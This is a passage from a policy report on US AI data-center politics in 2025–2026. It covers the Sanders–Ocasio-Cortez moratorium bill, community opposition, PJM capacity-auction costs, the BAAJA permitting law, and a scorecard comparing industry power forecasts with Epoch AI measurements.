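- Elon Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.
- Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed to coordinate on superintelligence.

Sanders also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%.

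The bill does not use the term "AGI" or cite the dates that companies gave the government, such as Altman's forecast of AGI during Trump's term. The closest it comes to an AGI forecast is Suleyman's prediction. An AI that could do most office work would nearly meet Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. Eighteen months from the bill's introduction would be September 2027, within the period that Anthropic had given the White House for powerful AI.

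Senator Bernie Sanders accepted much of the AI companies' argument but drew the opposite conclusion. If very capable AI is close and needs enormous data centers, a government that fears such AI can slow its development by stopping construction. According to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the aim is to slow AI's development "to give democracy a chance to catch up."

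The bill would halt new construction and work already underway, including upgrades to existing sites. It covers any data center used for AI at scale, and any other data center above 20 megawatts that has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. At 1,400 watts per chip, 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 chips.

Congress could end the moratorium only by passing laws that:

- require the government to approve AI products before their release
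- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities

At least one law would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Because these conditions go far beyond safety, a dispute over union jobs or subsidies could keep construction stopped even if the government learned to test AI reliably.

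Several of the executives Sanders quotes had made their support for slowing down conditional on others doing the same. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too, and Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies joined. The bill would stop American construction first, then put pressure on other countries by barring sales of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Since the United States has no such laws itself, the ban would probably cover almost the whole world at first.

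That would make it harder for American companies to move their data centers to the Gulf states, a move that Aschenbrenner and the Institute for Progress had feared. But it would not stop China from building data centers with its own chips.

### Campaigners who want to limit computing

Before data centers became unpopular, people who fear that AI could escape human control had already called for a pause. Sanders quotes two of their appeals. In a March 2023 letter, more than 1,000 people, including Musk, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a later statement, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it.

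The passages in the bill are about training and development. Sanders turned them into a rule about construction, which is easier to enforce because a government can see a construction site more easily than a training run. But a moratorium would also block new data centers that only run existing models for customers, while a company could keep training new models in the data centers it already has.

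Better methods would also keep making those data centers more useful. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, the rate Amodei had estimated, companies could do with their existing chips after a two-year moratorium what would have taken 16 times as many chips at the start. A halt to construction might therefore slow AI considerably without preventing AGI. But the estimated rate may be too high for a period when computing is scarce, since researchers need computing to find better methods.

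The bill got attention from readers concerned with AI safety. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, began its summary with the warnings from executives and scientists. According to the post, the moratorium would last until Congress passed an AI safety law, but the bill sets other conditions as well.

### What most opponents care about

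The public worries more about water, electricity and bills than about AGI. In Gallup's May poll, opponents cited water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher utility bills (15%), according to Pluribus News. Lansing residents worried about an aging grid, wetlands, noise and a plan to take as much as 700,000 gallons of lake water on hot days. Levy (2026) reported that the main concerns in Texas were ranchland, rural life and scarce water.

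The Annenberg survey gives stronger evidence because it measured opinions of AI and of data centers at the same time. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months. Meanwhile, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years stayed at about 39%, and the share who thought the government regulated AI too little stayed at 68%. Growing fear of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition.

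CNBC found a similar split among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Almost 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home.

Still, AI reduces support for the projects somewhat. Meyer reports that Americans are much more likely to favor a data center that runs online banking, streaming or GPS than one that runs AI. Executives' forecasts may contribute to the opposition by making people afraid for their jobs. But the pauses in New York and Texas are based on ordinary concerns about the grid, costs and the environment. The AGI argument is prominent in Sanders's bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the bill also includes those concerns.

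### What the companies offered

In March 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told the White House that the industry was approaching AGI. In August 2026, he told Axios that companies had to "answer the mail on issues like electricity and water" and make sure communities got a good deal (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). TeraWulf's Langlais also talked about grid reliability, the environment and local benefits.

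Two companies are too few to show that the whole industry changed its message, but AGI would be a poor argument for persuading a town to accept a data center. The benefits would go to the whole country or the world, while the town would get the noise and the power lines. The same executives also predict that AI will take many people's jobs.

In August, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers. The fund equals about 2% of what OpenAI expects one gigawatt of capacity to cost. In October, Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" and wrote that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular" after a financial deal. Companies had already voluntarily pledged to supply their own power.

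Money may be the right way to win support for data centers. In Heatmap's October poll, the most popular reason to support one was the tax revenue it could bring. But many states have given up part of that revenue through tax breaks, which the industry defends. Virginia exempts most data centers from sales tax on computer equipment. New York has exemptions too, which Governor Hochul wants to repeal.

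Critics of the pauses also warned that construction would go elsewhere. Opponents of Hochul's order said the state would lose jobs and investment would leave, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Dorsey and Wagoner predicted in July that moratoriums would push projects to places with more predictable rules, such as Texas and Florida. Abbott stopped new grid connections in Texas in August, and the state elected Hinojosa in November.

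Dorsey and Wagoner also warned that China was investing in its own data centers while its state media encouraged opposition to American ones. They put China's investment at $6.1 billion, which would pay for about an eighth of a gigawatt at OpenAI's cost per gigawatt. Either the figure is much too low or the investment is a weak reason for alarm.

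## 2026: who pays for grid connections, and the December permitting law

A new data center can raise household electricity bills several states away, because utilities on the same grid share much of the cost of power plants and transmission lines. In 2026, regulators, the White House and Congress all tried to shift more of that cost to technology companies. Congress did so in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) called the act's permitting provisions the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades.

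### How a data center raises other people's bills

PJM, the grid operator that serves northern Virginia's data centers, pays power plants for the electricity they produce and for being available when demand peaks. An auction sets the price of that availability, called capacity. Plant owners submit offers, and PJM accepts the cheapest until it has enough capacity to meet its forecast of peak demand, plus a reserve. It then pays every accepted plant the highest price it accepted.

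A small increase in forecast demand can therefore raise the payment to every plant in the region. PJM buys roughly 135,000 megawatts, so each extra $100 per megawatt per day costs its customers about $4.9 billion a year.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Cost to a household using 2 kilowatts at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $21 a year |
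| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $197 a year |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $240 a year |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $243 a year |

The last column is for a household whose supplier passes on the whole price. Some utilities own their plants or buy power years ahead, so their customers' bills rise later or by less. The last two prices would have been higher without a cap, which PJM adopted after Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint about the auctions.

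Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated the data centers' share by recalculating the auctions without them. It attributed $23.1 billion, or 49%, of the cost of the last three auctions in the table to data centers. Data centers pay part of that sum because they also buy capacity. Costs also rose because old plants had closed, new ones were waiting for grid connections, and PJM had started giving many plants less credit for reliability.

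The monitor's estimate includes data centers that did not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. Before the auction for 2027, PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts and attributed nearly 5,100 of those to data centers. A developer's overconfident forecast can therefore raise electricity bills before construction starts, and households will still have paid the higher price if the data center never opens.

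Transmission costs spread in a similar way. For its largest new lines, PJM divides half the cost among all its utilities in proportion to their peak demand, and the other half according to who is expected to use the line. The cost of a substation next to a data center is easier to assign, because the substation plainly serves one customer. Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, cites an expert who said that with regional upgrades it is harder to determine who benefits and how to divide the cost between jurisdictions. A new line may serve a data center in Virginia, relieve congestion in Maryland and let a Pennsylvania power plant sell more electricity.

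### The dispute over federal control of connections

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider taking charge of connecting large customers to the interstate transmission system. His proposal covered customers above 20 megawatts, a fifth of the threshold in Trump's July order on data center permits. Customers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades their connections required. They could get their connection requests studied faster if they agreed to cut their use when the grid was under strain or brought their own power plants. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026.

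The proposal raised a legal question about the limits of federal authority. FERC already set the terms for connecting power plants to transmission lines, and the Energy Department argued that connecting a large customer to the same lines is also a matter of interstate transmission. But a data center that buys electricity from its local utility is a retail customer, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. The national association of state utility regulators urged FERC to respect the states' authority. Its members also had a practical concern, because they have to approve the rates through which a utility recovers its spending, whoever orders the connection.

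FERC addressed some of the same problems by ordering PJM to write rules for data centers located next to power plants, the arrangement it had rejected in Amazon's case in 2024. According to *Spotlight BYOG* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, those rules had to reduce the risk to reliability and keep costs from shifting to other customers. PJM responded with a voluntary plan to let large customers that bring their own generation connect it sooner.

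FERC also issued a "show cause" order on large customers, which requires a grid operator to defend its existing rules or propose new ones. In *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Howland (2026) reported in July that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not settle who would pay for upgrades to the wider network. This omission was serious for ratepayers because a data center can pay for its entire connection to the grid and still leave its neighbors with most of the cost of a new regional line.

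The Energy Department took up the cost of power plants separately. In January 2026 the White House and governors in the region urged PJM to hold a special auction for new plants that technology companies would pay for under 15-year contracts. In October the department told FERC that PJM should be able to track whether each large project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled. That would help PJM charge the customers "responsible for those investments," according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). Even with tracking, somebody would have to pay for plants built because of wrong forecasts.

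### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to fund new power supplies for their data centers, the upgrades needed to deliver the power, and other supporting infrastructure. Tiber Creek Group notes that they also promised to pay whether or not they use the electricity. That promise is the most valuable to ratepayers because it covers stranded costs.

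The pledge is voluntary, and a household can't use it to dispute a bill. Its terms become legally binding only when a company signs them into a contract with a utility, or when regulators write them into a tariff, the schedule of rates and conditions that a utility must follow. The pledge also covers only the companies that signed it, and many data centers belong to other developers, which lease them to technology companies.

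A company that keeps its promise can still raise its neighbors' bills for a while. If its data center opens in 2027 and its power plant in 2030, it competes with everyone else for the same capacity for those three years, which can push up the auction price even if the company pays its own bill in full.

Utilities and state regulators have been writing more enforceable terms. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, by Martucci (2026), reports Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that the number of active and proposed tariffs for large customers had risen sharply since early 2025. An upfront payment gives the utility money before it builds. An exit fee covers what remains unpaid if the customer leaves, and a ramp schedule commits the customer to a timetable for increasing its use. These terms may also make demand forecasts more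 accurate, because developers with speculative projects have good reason to avoid them.

### What BAAJA changes about lawsuits and permits

Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced BAAJA on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19 by inserting it into H.R. 2347, a tax bill that the House had already passed. The House accepted the Senate's version 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that the law still includes a provision on damages for sexual assault, the original subject of the tax bill.

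The changes to environmental lawsuits took effect immediately. The comparison below follows Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026):

| Subject | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If the court finds the review flawed | It could cancel the approval or stop construction | It can only send the review back, and the project may proceed |
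| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury | People directly harmed who raised the issue during public comment |
| Nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act | Last five years | Last ten years |
| State refusal to certify water quality | Allowed on broad grounds | Requires clear and convincing evidence |
| Endangered species reviews | Separate timetable | Shorter and tied to NEPA deadlines |

States also have to decide within nine months on water certification for specified gas and transmission projects. The requirement to comment before suing applies only where the comment period falls after December 3, but the 150-day limit applies to any suit filed on or after that date.

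The new rule on remedies may matter more than the deadline. Under the old law, an opponent who won in court could often stop construction while the agency redid its review. Now the developer can keep building, and a court can't issue a preliminary injunction for a possible NEPA violation alone. An opponent could therefore win the case after a pipeline is built. People who never read a project's original notice may also lose their chance to sue, because they will not have commented.

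Supporters argue that most lawsuits delay projects without revealing a flaw. Joule Post cites two studies that support them. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full environmental impact statements faced court challenges. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed the projects by 3.9 years on average.

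Both figures probably overstate what a typical project will gain. Opponents tend to sue over large or controversial projects, which might have taken longer anyway, and the second study covers only disputes that were appealed. The 71% also means agencies lost more than a quarter of the energy cases. In such cases, the new law lets construction continue despite a defective review.

Resolving lawsuits faster does not give a project its permits, either. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that finishing a NEPA review does not approve a project, because agencies generally issue approvals under other laws. BAAJA also sets new deadlines for federal project reviews (Patel, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*, 2026). It exempts upgrades to existing gas pipelines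 and better wires on existing transmission lines from detailed NEPA review (R Street Institute, *BAAJA Blast Part 2*, 2026).

Agencies will need enough staff to meet the deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argued that Congress had to authorize and then provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, a year after the date by which Anthropic had wanted data centers on federal land to have their main approvals.

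BAAJA makes it harder for neighbors to stop an approved project in court, and it also protects developers from the government itself. A president can stop a project by withdrawing its permit or never deciding on it, and Trump had used such powers against offshore wind farms. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes the law's response as firm deadlines and limits on agencies' authority, backed by strong remedies.

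### Transmission lines and data centers' bills

BAAJA gives the federal government broader authority over interstate transmission, which Anthropic had asked for in July 2025. FERC's existing power to approve lines over a state's objections had become practically unusable. *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, Utility Dive, 2026) reports that Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, considered the cost-sharing rules probably the most important part of the law.

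A permit to build a transmission line is little use if nobody agrees to pay for the line. A state in the middle of the route may get the towers while customers at either end get the cheaper power. Its regulators then have good reason to reject the route and refuse to share the cost.

The law requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and to use the money to reduce what other customers pay. States can add protections from a set of policies called the Ratepayer Protection Floor. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the law, $35 billion more than they might collect under existing policy. The authors work for the consulting firm Grid Strategies, and the philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the study.

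The estimate depends on how many data centers open. If developers cancel projects after utilities have started building lines for them, the utilities will have fewer data centers to charge for the same lines. In that case, an exit fee or upfront payment protects ratepayers better.

Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*, writes that the law is designed to make developers pay for their own power. The law also sets up a program to give local governments technical advice about data centers, which could help a small county negotiate with a much larger company. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, expected the bill to change how developers negotiate with utilities and plan on-site power generation.

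Most data center sites need little federal environmental review, so the new limits on NEPA lawsuits help mainly with the power lines, pipelines and power plants that supply them. The limits would not fix state-level delays like the one at Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned 2.45-gigawatt data center in New Mexico. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson 2026) reports that Oracle was preparing to bring in natural gas by truck because state permitting problems had delayed the project's pipeline. The new rules on water certification might help similar pipelines elsewhere.

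The law may do less for power plants waiting in the queue for a grid connection. Joule Post reports that projects with about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage were in the queue at the end of 2024, and points out that a permitting law cannot speed up grid studies. BAAJA includes measures on the queue, but utilities and grid operators still have to do the engineering.

### Where the provisions came from

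Congress had been trying to pass a permitting law since long before AI companies asked for one, and much of BAAJA comes from earlier bills:

| Provision | Earlier bill |
|---|---|
| 150 days to sue | Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024 |
| Narrower reviews, fewer eligible plaintiffs and weaker court remedies | SPEED Act, passed by the House in December 2025 |
| Protection against revoked permits and missed deadlines | CERTAIN Act and FREEDOM Act |
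| Ten-year nationwide water permits | AEMI Act of 2026 |
| Large electricity users bear their own costs | Ratepayer Protection Act |

Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso wrote the 2024 bill. It applied the 150-day limit to every kind of energy project, according to *Final Summary and Analysis of Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024* (2024) by Friends of the Earth, which opposed the bill. The bill failed because of unresolved political demands, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Republicans wanted to end the Biden administration's restrictions on exporting liquefied natural gas. Neither the 150-day limit nor the bill's failure had anything to do with AGI.

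The SPEED Act got further. Eleven Democrats voted for it in the House, including its cosponsor Jared Golden of Maine. He said after the vote that the country needed "robust power production that does not discriminate between energy sources," the trade magazine ENR reported. He cited jobs, prices and energy independence.

In the Senate, Heinrich, Whitehouse and Brian Schatz of Hawaii said their support depended on curbing Trump's campaign against offshore wind. House Republicans had amended the SPEED Act to protect his actions, which Heatmap called a poison pill. The FREEDOM Act offered the senators the protection they wanted. The *CERTAIN Act Section by Section*, from Representative Scott Peters' office, describes another version of that protection, under which developers could go to court when an agency suspended a permit or missed a deadline.

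Other parts came from people with different aims. The longer water permits appear in the Office of Senator Armstrong's *AEMI Act Section by Section* (2026). Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican who used to run a pipeline company, also wanted nationwide permits for pipelines. Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *Congressional Bill Tracker 2026* lists the Ratepayer Protection Act, which had sponsors from both parties and named data centers as an example of the large users it addressed.

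### Who lobbied for it

The data center industry lobbied for permitting reform. In September 2025 its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, signed a letter to Congress with oil, gas, mining, renewable energy and manufacturing associations. The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, both of which had proposed federal sites for AI data centers, also signed. The letter said that faster permits would let American companies "build the data centers needed to lead in artificial intelligence." It also made arguments about electricity prices and manufacturing.

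Johnson, a critic of the law, matches the letter's three main demands to parts of BAAJA. The coalition wanted the SPEED Act's provisions, limits on state water certification, and faster approval of transmission lines paid for by the customers who benefit. This close match doesn't show that data center companies wrote the law, because the coalition endorsed a bill that already existed and the oil industry had its own reasons for wanting the water provisions. In the same month as the letter, the American Petroleum Institute (2025) asked for strict limits on state reviews, arguing that delays raised consumers' bills and hurt American competitiveness.

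The industries' case to Congress did not depend on AGI. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2026 complained that uncertain permits discouraged investment, disrupted jobs, raised costs and made energy less reliable, according to the Carbon Capture Coalition's *EPW Committee Hearing Summary* (2026). At the signing, the head of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce spoke for a coalition of nearly 1,000 business organizations. In the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026), she credited the law with lowering costs, creating jobs and helping the economy grow, and did not mention AI. The administration also emphasized household costs in the title of the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

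### Why it passed in 2026

Judging by the votes, Democrats' reasons seem to have mattered most. BAAJA got 62 votes in the Senate, only two more than the 60 usually required to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least nine of those votes came from non-Republicans. In the House, Blum counted 46 Democrats in favor. Without them, the bill would have had 203 votes, ten short of a majority of those voting.

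Eleven House Democrats had voted for the SPEED Act a year earlier. BAAJA offered Democrats more: new transmission powers, protection for wind and solar permits, and higher charges for data centers. Many of them had just campaigned on protecting voters from data centers' electricity costs. The bill's supporters also felt pressure to act quickly, because they thought it less likely to pass in 2027, when Democrats would control the House.

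AI companies may have helped permitting reform most by being unpopular. In *Permitting Reform Helps AI Buildout, Even With Tech Playing the Villain*, Vaughan reports that people who had spent years working on permitting were thankful that the technology industry had given Congress a villain. A member could vote to make pipelines and power lines easier to build and tell voters that the bill made data centers pay. AI's demand for power was also a reason to build them, and both that demand and the industry's unpopularity would exist with or without forecasts that AGI would arrive soon.

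### Clean-power companies against environmental groups

BAAJA divided people who usually work together. Wind and solar companies need long transmission lines to carry power from windy and sunny regions to cities, and lawsuits had delayed many of their projects. The American Clean Power Association praised the law. Evergreen Action, a climate group, also supported it in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) and denied that the law favored data centers.

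Most environmental groups opposed the bill. Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, said it "fast-tracks all kinds of projects that should never be built," naming data centers and immigration detention centers. She also called it an affront to tribal sovereignty. The limits on NEPA lawsuits apply to gas pipelines as well as solar farms, and Trump's appointees will run the agencies for two more years. But groups fighting the bill told St. John that its transmission reforms were vital to the country's climate goals.

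Within hours of the bill's release, opponents planned to tie it to data centers in their messaging, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap describes. Some supporters answered that the bill would not help data centers at all. Heatmap rejected both that claim and the opposite one, that the bill was an unqualified gift to the industry.

The two sides disagree partly about which projects will use the law first. If developers mainly build transmission lines over the next few years, the gains for wind and solar could outweigh the harm from weaker lawsuits. But gas developers may move faster, because they have the administration's support and technology companies willing to pay for power now. The protection against revoked permits would then cover their projects too, and a later president who wanted to stop a gas pipeline would face the same limits that Democrats had demanded to protect offshore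 wind.

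## How the power forecasts compare with what had happened by December 2026

Few of the forecasts by AI executives and others were due by December 2026. The table scores those that outsiders can check. Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Score |
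|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has more than 2 gigawatts (Altman, September 2025) | End of 2025 | It had 1.9 | Nearly right |
| The largest cluster has 1 million H100s and draws 1 gigawatt (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | 2026 | The largest site has the equivalent of 1.5 million and can draw 1.2 before cooling | Right about the site |
| Stargate's Lordstown data center is running (OpenAI, September 2025) | End of 2026 | No large-scale construction visible in April | Probably missed |
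| Two Stargate sites can reach 1.5 gigawatts (OpenAI, September 2025) | March 2027 | The larger one should be complete in late 2028 | Not due; unlikely |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic, March 2025) | Late 2026 or 2027 | Models meet part of the definition | Not due |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI (Anthropic, March 2025) | End of 2027 | Roughly 20 to 40 in total | Not due; needs a very fast 2027 |
| One training run uses 2 gigawatts (Anthropic, July 2025) | 2027 | About 40 megawatts or less for most 2026 Claude models | Not due; looks too high |
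| One training run uses 5 gigawatts (Anthropic, July 2025) | 2028 | Largest site under construction will have 2.3 before cooling | Not due; unlikely |
| At least 50 gigawatts for AI in total (Anthropic, July 2025) | 2028 | Roughly 20 to 40 | Not due; plausible |
| The largest cluster draws 10 gigawatts (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | 2028 | Same site as above, 2.3 | Not due; unlikely |
| Stargate spends $500 billion, enough for about 10 gigawatts (OpenAI, January 2025) | January 2029 | About 1.2 running and 8 under construction | Not due; possible |
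| AGI (Altman, January 2025) | January 2029 | No agreed test | Not due |
| AI may need 100 gigawatts (OpenAI, November 2024) | 2030 | Roughly 20 to 40 in the US | Not due |
| OpenAI has 250 gigawatts (Altman, September 2025) | 2033 | Perhaps 5 to 6 | Not due |

### How much power American AI has

In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 with cooling and other overhead. These totals only approximate US AI capacity, because some of the sites are abroad and Epoch misses many small ones. The figures for single sites are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

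Chip sales provide a check. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold worldwide by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, and got about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the United States had between 45 and 70% of that, the two shares given in Anthropic's sources, it had 14 to 21 gigawatts. Some of those chips had not yet been installed.

An estimate based on electricity use is slightly lower. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* puts AI-focused data centers at around 2% of American consumption, or an average of about 9 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, such sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, so their total capacity would have been 12 to 16 gigawatts.

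Both checks describe the situation about a year before December 2026. The world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while chips were becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power it needed roughly doubled. Another doubling in 2026 would have brought the United States to 24 to 42 gigawatts. Together with Epoch's count of sites, this suggests a range of 20 to 40 gigawatts for December 2026.

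Anthropic's July 2025 forecast of at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 looks reasonable. To reach 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028, capacity would have to grow by 12% a year if it starts at 40 gigawatts, or by 58% a year if it starts at 20. Both rates are well below the recent growth rate.

The company's March 2025 target was harder to meet because it called for 50 gigawatts on top of what AI already had, and a year earlier. Goldman Sachs expects demand from all American data centers, including those not used for AI, to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 41 in 2026 and 66 in 2027. Since data centers need more capacity than they use, that 35-gigawatt increase could mean about 50 gigawatts of extra capacity. But 25 of the 35 gigawatts would have to arrive in 2027 alone, and Goldman expected only 50 to 60% of upcoming capacity to open on time.

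*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centers' electricity use in 2024 at the low end of what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had expected, mainly because companies had shipped fewer AI chips than earlier data showed. But the laboratory's central forecast for 2028, 464 terawatt-hours, is in the middle of its old range. That is an average of 53 gigawatts for all data centers. Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts of AI capacity is still consistent with this forecast, because that capacity, running at 60 to 80%, would account for 57 to 75% of the average.

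The outlook for 2030 is less settled. Berkeley's central forecast is 649 terawatt-hours. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers would need 148 gigawatts of grid connections, assuming they use only half the capacity they ask for. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 gigawatts of installed capacity, 52% more than the company's December 2025 forecast. The forecast rose mainly because developers had announced another 101 gigawatts of projects, and announcements are weak evidence of what will open. OpenAI's 100 gigawatts for AI would be 85% of BloombergNEF's total for all data centers.

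The International Energy Agency is more cautious. In November 2026 it projected that data centers worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. If the agency and Berkeley were both right, the United States would account for about 65% of the world's data-center electricity use, up from almost half, so one of them is probably wrong.

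### The largest sites

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a 1-gigawatt cluster in 2026 is the most accurate of the long-range forecasts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and its equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts. The Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, is slightly smaller. That site cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, in line with Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions."

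Even his crude assumption of 1,000 watts per chip was about right. Colossus 2 needs 1,000 to 1,200 watts to do the work of one H100, including the 20 to 40% added for cooling and other overhead. The figure is not higher because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Forecasts a year ahead are easier because the buildings already appear in satellite images. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s.

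No single site will probably reach the 10 gigawatts that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2028. The largest project on Epoch AI's November list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. The list omits planned sites where construction has not started, but those are unlikely to reach 10 gigawatts in two years. A company could still link several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a study of a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though its researchers expected companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

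No company had a 5-gigawatt data center like the one OpenAI described to Biden's officials in 2024. The Portsmouth project in Ohio would be twice that size, but only 0.8 gigawatts of it is due to open in 2028.

### Stargate's construction record

The planned capacities below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven sites, and include cooling.

| Site | Planned gigawatts | Latest known status |
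|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Almost complete in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Construction well underway in October |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Steel frame and roofing for the first building in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work in April |
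| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 | Some land cleared in April |

The Abilene site had only about 0.3 gigawatts running in April. Epoch AI had first estimated 0.6 gigawatts, but halved the figure after a statement from Oracle implied that far less was working. By November the site had 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1.15 gigawatts with a typical allowance for cooling in Texas. That put it on Epoch's schedule for completion by the end of the year.

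OpenAI had about 8 gigawatts under construction at the other sites. Nearly halfway through Stargate's four years, about an eighth of the 10 gigawatts was running. Large data centers open late in a building program, which partly explains the low share. But Epoch expected all five of the other large sites to finish in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay of a few months at any of them would push that site past the January 2029 deadline.

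Some promises have already failed or been scaled back. In September 2025 OpenAI described a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene. It later decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took a neighboring 900-megawatt project. OpenAI also said the Lordstown data center was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam County could grow to 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the Lordstown site was mainly a factory for servers and other equipment. The town had banned future data centers.

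The Texas and New Mexico sites show how developers get around the wait for a grid connection. At least three of the seven sites will burn gas in their own power plants. On November 19, 2026, VoltaGrid received a state permit for 620 gas engines, totaling 2,582 megawatts, at the Shackelford County site. Texas issued it only after a two-month pause in approving gas plants for data centers. VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the site needs. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas 2026) estimates that data centers in Texas now have permits for about 26 gigawatts of such gas plants.

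In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) still projected that the site would have computing power equivalent to about 5.1 million H100s in late 2028, more than three times what Colossus 2 has.

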